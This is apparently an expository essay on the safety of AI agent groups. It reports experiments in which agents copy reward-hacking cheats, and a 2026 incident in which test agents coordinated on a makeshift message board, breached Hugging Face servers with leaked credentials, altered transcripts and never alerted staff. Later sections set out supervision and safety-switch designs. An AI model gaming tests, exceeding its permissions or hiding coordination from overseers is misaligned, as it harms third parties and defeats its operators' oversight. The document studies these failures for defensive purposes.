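A group of agents can also settle on breaking a rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with a form of cheating called reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The rules forbade writing code to fit the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it deliberately wrote code that returned the wrong answer instead of failing the faulty test or reporting it.

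Vaid ran 17 experiments on six commercial models, fixing the designs and predictions in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

One sentence in the teams' instructions explains that increase, which only looks like an effect of the group. It said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. After he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 cheated.

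The effect of seeing a cheat was much larger. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
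| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop the next agent from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent then saw the cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 cheated. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why agents copied the same code far more often when it was labelled "accepted". The cheat may also supply a method, since every honest solution fails and the cheat is the only working code in view. The copying of rejected cheats supports this second explanation. Rejecting a cheat therefore removes the permission, but later agents can still learn the method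 if the cheat stays in the record.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents kept silent. Across the networks, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for the others. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

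The habit seems to outlast the task mainly when the agent keeps its memory. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. An operator could therefore remove most of the effect by starting new agents. This would not help if the cheat had entered the manufacturer's training data for the next model, a case that Vaid leaves open.

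Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

The results may not hold elsewhere, because 14 of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The ranking of the models may not hold either. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

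### The message board of July 2026

That summer, a larger case arose unplanned while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

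The isolation failed, and agents found a shared place to leave messages and a way to reach the internet. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the later attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

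The agents divided the work, with some looking for security flaws, some searching for passwords, and others concentrating on coordination. About ten hours after the board began, a newly started agent received the founder's notes and started handing out assignments. METR estimates that this agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of the 30 agents METR sampled, 9 had received work that traced back to it. The agents also adopted commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid disrupting one another. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but tell the others something useful.

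Nobody had appointed a coordinator. Leading roles can also form among much simpler agents. In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three simulated agents to push a box around obstacles and measured how much each agent's action changed when another agent's state changed slightly. In some runs the same agent led throughout, and in others the lead changed with the phase of the task. The study shows that a hierarchy can form without language or a human example to copy, though three simulated agents reveal little about 1,200 language models.

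An operator who wanted to stop the group probably could not have done so by removing a single leader. By METR's rough estimate, the coordinator's share of assignments fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent on 11 July, as it became less active and other coordinators took on more.

The intrusion grew out of an attempt to cheat. Within hours the agents had found a shortcut that produced the flag for any task, but they believed the grader would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. They began looking for information about the grader on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July an agent posted login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and the next day hundreds of agents turned to breaking in. About 700 took part, running their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloading four private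 code repositories. OpenAI's grader did not check for the specified weakness, so this work did not improve the agents' scores, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, and linked that activity to Hugging Face the next day.

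The account has gaps. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on AI agents to read most of them. It warns that these AI readers made errors and may have exaggerated the group's coordination. The agents in the group had also altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Their coordination was not perfect, since one agent complained on the board that others had "ignored our pause requests".

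OpenAI was not the only company whose agents made contact in this way. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the UK's AI Security Institute saw copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinate with other agents across separate test runs.

### Agents that declined

Some agents read the board and refused to take part. One noted that others were breaking into Hugging Face's servers and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't." Other agents stayed but objected to particular steps. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, a second vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. OpenAI reports that a few agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

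Few of the agents best placed to refuse did so. METR found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it, which leaves at most about 50 that did not. Nearly every agent using the board at the height of the attack took part, so most of those among the 1,200 that did not join had probably left or stopped running by then, rather than refused.

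The agents also kept their objections within the group. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI's staff and that none did. An agent that refused to take part stayed out of the attack, but the operator learned nothing from its refusal.

### Four conditions

OpenAI traces the behaviour to several conditions that reinforced one another. The easiest to measure is the number of tasks with no known solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. These make up 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's developers estimate that agents cannot solve 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks by the intended route.

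The agents rarely gave up on such a task. Those that drove the incident used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, and OpenAI found that some tried riskier strategies as they went on. Training had probably encouraged this. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that some received a reward after using methods OpenAI had not intended.

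The habit of looking for partners may also come from training. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work and talk to one another through a dedicated tool. It believes that the research model carried this habit over to settings without the tool. Typically, an agent left itself a note in an outside system, and another agent found the note and realised that the place could be used for messages. Such cases became more frequent during the training run. This is OpenAI's explanation of its own model, and METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

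Finally, agents took on goals from their peers without much scrutiny. One agent was going to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that it had no permission, and paused. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second had no more authority than it did.

### Warnings in May and June

Agents had used a message board before the one of 8 July. During training on 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents soon found such notes and began leaving their own. By late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using this earlier board, and had also seen agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to.

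On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI has not shown that they were careless, and their decision is easier to understand given that agents in a hacking test are expected to set off security alerts.

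A week later the agents' traffic brought down an internal service. The security team found that agents had gained administrator rights. It took the service offline and closed the routes the agents had used, which erased the message board as a side effect. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. They treated the incident as a break-in, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

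A new board had appeared by the next day. The research model had been in training while the old board existed, so deleting the messages did not remove whatever the model had learned from using them. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests.

OpenAI was both manufacturer and operator, but the same gap in knowledge that exists between the two warehouse companies arose between its own teams. One team had seen the message board in May, and another had to decide in July whether it was safe to continue. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

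### A property of the group or a fault in each agent

Something new may have appeared in the group during the incident, or communication may have spread a familiar fault, cheating for reward, that each agent already had.

Michael Morris, who studies how human groups form norms, takes the first view. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents behaved like a tribe rather than a swarm. Members of a swarm react to their neighbours, as birds in a flock do, while members of a tribe share norms, make sacrifices for the group and build institutions that outlast individual members. The commands, the risky experiments and the handover from one coordinator to the next all fit the description of a tribe. However, language models learn from human writing, so they may produce human-looking institutions without any of the instincts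 that Morris believes underlie human ones.

The philosopher Christian List offers a way to describe such a group without assuming anything about instincts. He helped develop the idea of group agency, which treats firms and states as agents with their own goals. In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), he discusses whether the idea also applies to groups of AI agents.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, does not consider the incidents so unusual. *I'm the AGI that's wiping out humanity. Here's how* (Moon, 2026) quotes him calling them "totally preventable" and blaming badly designed test environments. He also says the agents did exactly what people had asked. That is an overstatement, because the instructions limited each agent to the specified weakness, and many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

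The fault seems to have begun in single agents, since METR reports that many were already looking for ways to cheat when they noticed the others. The agents' setup also mattered. OpenAI later tested how often a model tries to break into the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

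Vaid's results partly support this. In one experiment, he showed agents an accepted cheat and described it as either a teammate's work or the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it was described as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was described as their own. Most of the effect therefore came from seeing an accepted cheat, regardless of who had written it.

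But faults in individual agents do not explain everything. In the game with Q and M, no agent did anything wrong, yet the population still acquired a bias. Anthropic reported on its alignment research blog in 2026 that teams of agents, each trained to behave well, found more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents did. METR judges that the group in the July incident reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. An agent working alone would have no reason to sacrifice its task in an experiment meant to inform other agents.

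The two readings are compatible if a tendency to cheat explains why an agent looked for a way round its task, and communication explains how 700 agents, including some that had first hesitated, came to attack the same company within about a day. Running the same agents with and without a message board would show how much each contributed. This is no longer practical for the main model because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident and did not let METR query it.

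If the individual reading is right, containment is mostly the manufacturer's responsibility. The manufacturer can remove impossible tasks from training, reward agents for stopping when they are stuck, and test each model individually before release. Claude's 84 honest reports suggest that this can work, at least on one kind of task. Agents that never cheat could share a message board without spreading cheats.

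Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, think that well-behaved agents are necessary but not enough. Like Darius and colleagues, they warn that such agents can still behave badly as a group, and they add that no real environment will contain only well-behaved agents. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on return with the whole catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time. Bariach and Law therefore want people to put as much effort into the rules and incentives of the shared environment as into the agents themselves. The boats are only an analogy, but the case in which a single stubborn agent converted a population of 48 suggests that a few badly behaved agents can matter. Huang, Truong and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, make a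 similar case for agents that share limited resources.

If they are right, the operator has to manage what the agents share as well as how each one behaves. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it has passed tests the agents cannot see, and making sure that warnings reach a team before the work is accepted. Both steps require the operator to run the shared record, but in July 2026 the agents had made their own.

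## Supervising a group without commanding each member

If an operator sent each of twenty robots a new order every few seconds, the fleet would be centrally planned again and would lose the flexibility of self-organisation. The usual compromise is a supervising layer, called the observer/controller in Organic Computing, which watches the group as a whole and intervenes only when something goes wrong. *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing* (Richter, Mnif and colleagues, 2006) sets out the general design, and *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems* (Richter, 2009) develops its parts in detail.

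A warehouse with a central dispatcher stops when the dispatcher's computer crashes, but one with a supervising layer keeps working when that layer crashes, perhaps less efficiently. Nothing corrects the fleet, however, until the layer is running again.

### From raw data to a few indicators

The observer first samples data from the agents. In the warehouse it could read every robot's position and battery level once a second, store the readings in a log and work out speeds from successive positions. It then condenses the data into a few indicators for the whole fleet, smooths out noise and passes the result to the controller. Richter calls this set of indicators the system's fingerprint.

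A central observer rarely has the bandwidth or computing power to follow everything. Richter therefore lets the controller change what the observer measures, in how much detail and how often. When traffic in aisle 3 gets heavier, the observer can take more frequent readings there, but it must then take fewer elsewhere.

The observer also forecasts the indicators, because an intervention takes time to work. Richter describes two simple forecasts that any more elaborate method ought to beat. The first uses the latest value unchanged, and the second adds the latest change to it. If aisle 3 held nine robots a minute ago and holds twelve now, the first forecast for the next minute is twelve robots and the second is fifteen. A controller that intervenes at fourteen would act only on the second forecast.

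### Measuring order with entropy

Moez Mnif and Christian Müller-Schloer proposed an indicator that expresses emergence as a number. It uses entropy, the measure of disorder from Claude Shannon's information theory. The observer picks one attribute of the agents, such as the aisle they are in, and counts how many agents have each value. If pⱼ is the share of agents with value j, the entropy in bits is

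H = Σ pⱼ log₂(1/pⱼ)

Entropy is highest when the agents are spread evenly over all the values and zero when they all share one. Emergence is the shortfall from the maximum:

E = H_max − H

Dividing E by H_max gives a relative value between 0 and 1 and makes fleets with different numbers of aisles easier to compare. With 17 robots in one aisle and one in each of the other three, the large group contributes 0.85 × log₂(1/0.85) = 0.20 bits. The three single robots contribute 3 × 0.05 × log₂(20) = 0.65 bits, so the total is 0.85 bits.

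| Robots in aisles 1 to 4 | Entropy H | Emergence E | Relative emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2.00 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0.50 |
| 17, 1, 1, 1 | 0.85 bits | 1.15 bits | 0.58 |
| 20, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.00 bits | 1 |

A small shortfall means little, because random choices are seldom perfectly even. Twenty robots choosing their aisles at random would average about 1.89 bits, so an alarm that goes off below 1.95 bits would sound most of the time.

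A large shortfall shows that the robots have become concentrated, but not whether this is harmful or useful. Seventeen robots in aisle 1 may be stuck in a jam, or they may be there because nearly all of that morning's orders come from its shelves. Swapping the aisles also leaves the entropy unchanged, so it cannot distinguish a crowd in front of a fire exit from one beside the packing tables.

The result also depends on which attribute the observer measures. Suppose the robots have settled into one-way traffic, with five in each aisle, going up aisles 1 and 2 and down aisles 3 and 4. The entropy of their positions is 2 bits, the maximum. Ten robots are going each way, so the entropy of their directions is also at its maximum, 1 bit. Measured separately, neither attribute shows any order. If the observer records aisle and direction together, there are eight possible combinations, so the maximum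 entropy is 3 bits. The robots use only four of these combinations, which gives 2 bits, and the one-way pattern accounts for the missing bit. An observer finds such a pattern only if someone has chosen an attribute that reveals it. Richter acknowledges that the same system can count as self-organising under one description and as the opposite under another.

Entropy can also fall because of a command rather than self-organisation. If the operator closes three of four aisles, all the robots crowd into the fourth and entropy falls to zero. To tell the two causes apart, the controller has to keep a record of its own actions and the operator's.

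### Deciding when to intervene

Since entropy does not measure success, the controller needs a separate description of what the user wants. Müller-Schloer and colleagues provided one in a talk, given by Hartmut Schmeck in March 2008, that sorts a system's possible states into nested regions. The target space contains the states that fully meet the goals, such as a warehouse sending out every order by noon. The larger acceptance space contains those that meet the user's minimum, perhaps 95 per cent of orders. The survival space surrounds it and contains states from which control actions can still return the system to an acceptable one, as when closing an aisle clears a jam. The available actions no longer help in the "dead zone" outside these regions, which the warehouse might enter if a jam lasts until the trapped robots' batteries run flat.

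The regions help to decide whether the fleet or its operator should act. Müller-Schloer and colleagues call the fleet adaptive if it returns to the acceptance space without outside help, and merely adaptable if it returns only when someone intervenes. The operator can leave the fleet alone in the first case, but has to know which disturbances it can recover from without help, and only experience or simulation can show that.

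### Three ways to influence a group

Richter distinguishes three kinds of intervention. In one, the controller changes the agents' local rules, for example by raising the penalty each robot adds to its travel-time estimate for a crowded aisle. No robot receives a route, but all become more willing to take a detour. In the warehouse, the manufacturer would first have to make this penalty a control point.

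The controller can also change who communicates with whom. If the fleet keeps swinging between two aisles, the controller could have each count sent to only two robots. At most two robots would then move before the next count, which would let the aisles even out.

Finally, the controller can alter the environment, for example by closing an aisle or lowering the speed limit on a street. This works only if the agents can sense the change. For language-model agents, the environment includes the files and records they share, so removing an accepted cheat from a team's record also alters the environment.

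Richter tested an intervention of this kind on a simulated flock of chickens, a simple model of a technical swarm. When a bird is wounded, others crowd round and peck at it, sometimes until it dies, although no chicken has a rule about forming crowds. The observer measured the entropy of the birds' positions, which falls when they crowd together, and the controller could make a noise to scatter them. Crowds at the feeding troughs also lower entropy but do no harm, so Richter judged the controllers by the number of birds killed instead.

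A controller can overcorrect if it intervenes again before its first action has taken effect. Suppose it counts twelve robots in aisle 1 and diverts six, which need a minute to leave. If it counts again after ten seconds, it still finds about twelve and diverts six more, and the aisle ends up empty. Richter's controller therefore records each action and waits a fixed time before checking the result.

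### Why new rules start in simulation

The controller keeps its rules in a table. Each rule links a situation to an action and has a score for how well that action has worked. The controller uses the best-scoring rule that fits, observes the outcome after the delay and adjusts the score. Using the table is quick, but it doesn't help when no rule covers the situation.

A controller that learned from its mistakes on the warehouse floor could block aisles and delay orders. Richter therefore adds a second level, which generates new rules and tests them on a simulated copy of the system. Testing 50 rules on 20 minutes of traffic each would take almost 17 hours on the real floor, and many of the rules would be bad. A simulation that runs 1,000 times faster would take one minute. Only the best rule then goes into the table, where the controller can use it at once if a similar situation returns.

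Simulations simplify, so the rule that works best in the model may not work best on the floor. Small differences do not matter much, because the controller keeps adjusting the scores using real results. If worn wheels or a new floor covering make the model seriously wrong, somebody has to recalibrate it. Agents that learn add to this work, because their behaviour may change after the model is built.

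In the chicken experiments, Richter compared fixed rules with controllers that learned when and how to make the noise. How much learning could be sped up depended largely on how the designer had divided the task into smaller ones, so the supervising layer still needed an engineer who understood the problem.

### One supervisor, many or both

A supervising layer may consist of one observer/controller for the whole system, one for each agent, or a combination. A central supervisor can detect patterns that no single agent shows, but its workload grows with the number of agents. Local supervisors share the work and react quickly, but each has little information about the rest of the group.

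Frost and Nieße (2026), in *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints*, compared the central and the local version in a simulated neighbourhood. Its agents managed wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and households, and worked out together how to use as much of the neighbourhood's own electricity as possible. At time step 20, one compromised agent began sending false power values in its messages. The solutions got worse and left the range recorded in normal operation. The controller became active at step 36.

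The central controller sent every agent a new communication plan that left out the compromised agent. In the local version, one controller warned its neighbours, which warned theirs, until the whole system had excluded that agent. Both methods brought solution quality back into the normal range. The local version needed more messages, and message traffic sometimes rose above the normal maximum. A central controller can also reassign the excluded agent's solar panels to another agent, but a local controller often lacks the information to do this.

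In earlier work on the same system, however, Frost and Nieße found that local observers, one for each agent, detected false values most effectively. They also found that no arrangement of observers was reliable unless it could read the messages. By the same reasoning, counting the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July 2026 would have shown that they were communicating, but not that they were planning a break-in. Frost and Nieße recommend a layered design, with local observers that read the messages and a central one that watches only the overall traffic, so that private data can stay where they are. They describe a matching layered controller but did not test it.

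Their remedy of excluding one agent also suits faults caused by that agent. It would do little about the robots in front of the fire exit, because all of them are working as designed.

Richter reports another simulation, in which agents competed for shared resources. Its designers expected the central supervisor to do at least as well as the local ones, because it had more information. It did better only when conflict between the agents was low. As conflict increased, the local supervisors became more efficient despite their limited view. The designers concluded that a system should be able to switch between central and local supervision.

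Work on traffic signals led to a similar conclusion. In the organic traffic control project of Prothmann, Tomforde and their co-workers, each junction has its own observer/controller. It counts the approaching cars, picks signal timings from its table of rules and tries new timings in a traffic simulator to reduce delays and stops. Neighbouring junctions also coordinate to create green waves, in which cars meet one green light after another. The project's experiments used simulated streets. Tomforde, Kantert and Sick recall in *Measuring Self-organisation at Runtime* that leaving this coordination entirely to the junctions did not always help, while full central control was too slow. Two junctions might, for instance, set up a green wave that speeds their own traffic but holds up a busier road crossing between them. The developers therefore turned to hybrids that are only partly self-organised.

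### How much autonomy a system has

To say what "a certain degree" means, Müller-Schloer and colleagues compare the variety inside a system with the variety that its user can set. Let V_i be the logarithm of the number of internal configurations, and V_e the logarithm of the number of settings available from outside. The static degree of autonomy is

α = (V_i − V_e) / V_i

The fleet's 4²⁰ arrangements make V_i 40 bits, and the operator's four aisle switches make V_e 4 bits, so α = (40 − 4) ÷ 40 = 0.9. At α = 1, nobody could influence the fleet from outside. If the operator could also assign every robot to an aisle by hand, V_e would be 44 bits and α would be −0.1, meaning the controls would be more complicated than the fleet.

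This describes what the user could do. The dynamic degree of autonomy, β, describes what the user actually does over a period of time:

β = ∫(v_i − v_e) dt / ∫v_i dt

Here v_i and v_e are the bits of internal and external control action at each moment. If each robot chooses among four aisles 30 times an hour, the robots together make 600 choices of 2 bits each, or 1,200 bits. If the operator changes the aisle settings three times in that hour, at 4 bits each, then β = (1,200 − 12) ÷ 1,200 = 0.99.

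Müller-Schloer and colleagues say that a self-organising system allows controlled self-organisation if its static degree is small and its dynamic degree is high. They call these degrees of self-organisation, but they define static and dynamic degrees only for autonomy. If they mean autonomy, the user has many ways to intervene but seldom needs them. The warehouse meets the second condition but hardly meets the first, because its operator has only four switches.

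The formulas set no threshold for what counts as small enough, and they count options whether or not they are useful. Letting the operator choose among sixteen colours for the robots' lamps would add 4 bits to V_e and lower α to 0.8, but it would not help clear jams.

Tomforde and colleagues report a different measure from Schmeck and co-authors (2010), who write the degree of self-organisation as (k : m), where k is the number of control mechanisms and m the number of agents. The twenty robots have a degree of (20 : 20) if each has its own observer/controller, and (1 : 20) if they share one. Adding a central supervisor to the twenty local controllers gives (21 : 20). The design fixes these figures, so they stay the same however often each controller steps in. Tomforde and colleagues therefore want to measure self-organisation while a system runs, using the messages its agents exchange. This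 would also work for agents from several manufacturers whose software nobody else can inspect.

### Correcting norms that nobody set

The entropy measure detects order, but not whether that order is harmful. A designer can instead specify harmful patterns in advance and have the supervising layer look for them. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) does this for groups of learning agents. The designer declares norms, such as a limit on inequality between agents or a ban on collusion. The group has developed a harmful emergent norm if it keeps violating one of these rules more often than a set tolerance, even though no agent's own policy prescribes the violation.

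The method keeps a tamper-evident record of actions and messages and tests that record for lasting changes in behaviour. It then estimates which agents contributed most to a violation and intervenes on them by changing their rewards, modifying their decision rules or slowing their communication links.

Alqithami assigns responsibility by asking whether an event would still have happened if only a certain group of agents had been able to influence it, and averaging the answer over many such groups. If a jam needs both robot 3 and robot 7, each gets half the responsibility. If robot 3 alone is enough and robot 7 adds nothing, robot 3 gets all of it. If a jam needs all twenty robots, each gets a twentieth, so the supervisor has no reason to single out any of them.

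Alqithami ran 87,480 simulations of two tasks, most with up to 100 agents and some with 500. In some simulations, up to 10 per cent of the agents misbehaved deliberately. In 96 per cent of the 324 sets of conditions, the method reduced the share of interactions that broke a norm, compared with the same kind of learning agents without it. The median relative reduction was 11.9 per cent. The agents' total benefit hardly changed, and the effects on inequality were mixed.

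When some agents were misbehaving on purpose, the method took a median of 71 time steps to detect a violation. When 10 per cent of agents were doing so, it ranked the right agent first 97 per cent of the time. That is a good result for finding an agent planted to misbehave, but it does not show how well the method would assign responsibility for a pattern to which every agent contributes a little.

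Alqithami also proves that the long-run share of compromised interactions stays below 100 per cent if the expected cost of intervening exceeds an adversary's expected gain. This guarantee is weak, since a share of 99 per cent would satisfy it. The cost also includes the supervisor's computing and messaging, and it is not obvious why these would deter an adversary.

Companies that run AI agents have few ready-made tools for supervising them as a group. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, examined 22 tools for managing such agents and found none that fully covered emergent behaviour in groups. They scored the tools against their own framework, so another assessor might judge the coverage differently.

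A declared norm makes the judgement that entropy leaves out, but, like a fixed limit, it covers only the harms that its designer anticipated.

### Working backwards from the wanted behaviour

All these methods wait for a pattern to appear and then correct it. Li, Ren and Lu (2026), in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, propose to start from the wanted pattern and work out which rules and constraints would produce it. They first write the usual, forward problem as

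Y = π(D(X, R, W))

X stands for the states of the agents, R for their rules of interaction and W for outside disturbances. D describes how the states change, and π condenses them into Y, the behaviour of the whole group. In the warehouse, the forward problem is to simulate a morning using the robots' route-choosing rule and count the robots in each aisle.

The inverse problem starts with the operator's targets for the group, such as no more than eight robots in any aisle and 95 per cent of orders out by noon. The designer then searches for rules, summary measures and outside controls that meet those targets. Li and colleagues also require, at a minimum, that the system meet its specification, do so consistently from run to run, and be open to formal checking.

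Li and colleagues acknowledge that this problem may have no solution, or several, and that a slight change in the target may require completely different rules. For example, an operator may want every robot to take the shortest route and no aisle to hold more than five robots, but it may be impossible to meet both goals. In general, no efficient method finds the best solution. They therefore settle for a simpler test, which checks whether the constraint strength a design needs stays below a critical value.

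Li and colleagues hypothesise that constraining a loose system a little improves all three qualities together, but that beyond some point further tightening works only at the expense of adaptability. In a small trial with 30 simulated agents covering an area, the constraint made almost no difference because the task was too easy. In another trial, with 40 agents looking for food, control and consistency began to decline at a constraint strength of about 0.36. They treat this as a preliminary sign and say that a proper test needs at least 1,000 runs, compared with the 50 and 60 they had.

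### The cost of supervising too tightly

Li and colleagues use a hypothetical drone swarm to illustrate the danger of constraining a group too tightly. The swarm's designer has set every safety constraint to the maximum. When a fallen tree blocks the way, all the drones swerve together, and the swarm swings back and forth without finishing its task. With constraints about 40 per cent looser, the swarm scatters briefly and recovers within three seconds. These figures were made up for the example and do not come from a test flight.

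Suppose the warehouse's supervising layer caps the number of robots in each aisle. Without a cap, the fleet can divide its robots among the aisles in 1,771 ways.

| Cap per aisle | Permitted divisions | Robots that fit if one aisle closes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 15 |
| 6 | 35 | 18 |
| 7 | 161 | 21 |
| 8 | 375 | 24 |

A cap of five robots per aisle keeps the entropy at 2.00 bits all day, which is perfect by that measure, but it prevents the robots from adapting to changing conditions. If most of the orders come from aisle 1, fifteen robots still have to stay in the other three, and a robot can change aisles only by trading places with another. If a fallen pallet closes an aisle, its five robots can't move elsewhere because the other aisles are full.

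A cap of seven is the lowest that leaves room for all twenty robots when one aisle closes. A cap of six protects better against crowding on ordinary days but strands two robots after a closure. The supervising layer could normally use six and raise it to seven when an aisle closes, but it would have to detect the closure before the two stranded robots blocked the others.

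## Hard limits on what the system may do

A cap on robots per aisle works only if the supervising layer detects a closure in time. Engineers can also add an action limit, a rule that checks each command from outside the AI component and blocks or alters an action before it takes effect. For example, a relay keeps a learning traffic-light controller from showing four greens. The relay can be simple because every combination of lights is either allowed or forbidden. Moving machines are harder to limit, because a robot travelling at full speed towards a wall breaks no rule until it hits the wall, when it is too late to intervene.

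### A simple controller in reserve

In "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001), Lui Sha proposed a general solution called Simplex, which pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex more broadly as a way to combine any two algorithms so that the result has the safety of one and the features of the other.

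Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs: a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot prove correct. The fast program rearranges the list through a small verified component that stops it from adding, deleting or changing items. A checker then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and it would still be correct if a person did the sorting in its place.

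A robot's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, since there may be no way to tell whether a command is the best one. Sha's design therefore checks only the state a command would lead to. If the simple controller could still handle that state, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise the switch rejects it and the simple controller takes over. In a warehouse robot, the advanced controller might be the learned driving software and the simple one a routine that brakes in a straight line.

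The switch has to act before the simple controller runs out of room. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety constraint at the moment, from recoverable ones, from which the simple controller can go on satisfying them. A robot moving towards a wall at speed v, with brakes that slow it by a metres per second every second, is in a recoverable state if its distance d from the wall satisfies

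v² ≤ 2ad

A robot moving at 2 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2 metres to stop, so at 1.5 metres from an obstacle it can no longer avoid a collision by braking. If the switch checks the distance ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so the switch must apply the brakes once the distance falls below 2.2 metres.

A fatal crash in April 2018 shows how little time there can be to recover. A pilot in the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, lost consciousness in a steep dive about 3,500 feet above the ground. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, nobody could have recovered safely from that dive angle below 2,300 feet. The jet was falling at about 640 feet a second, so it reached that height about two seconds later. The pilot began to pull up about one second before impact.

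Designers also have to decide when the simple controller should give control back. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of switch. An unlatched switch returns control as soon as the state is safe again, which can make a machine flip rapidly between controllers and wear out its parts. A latched switch returns control only after a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval.

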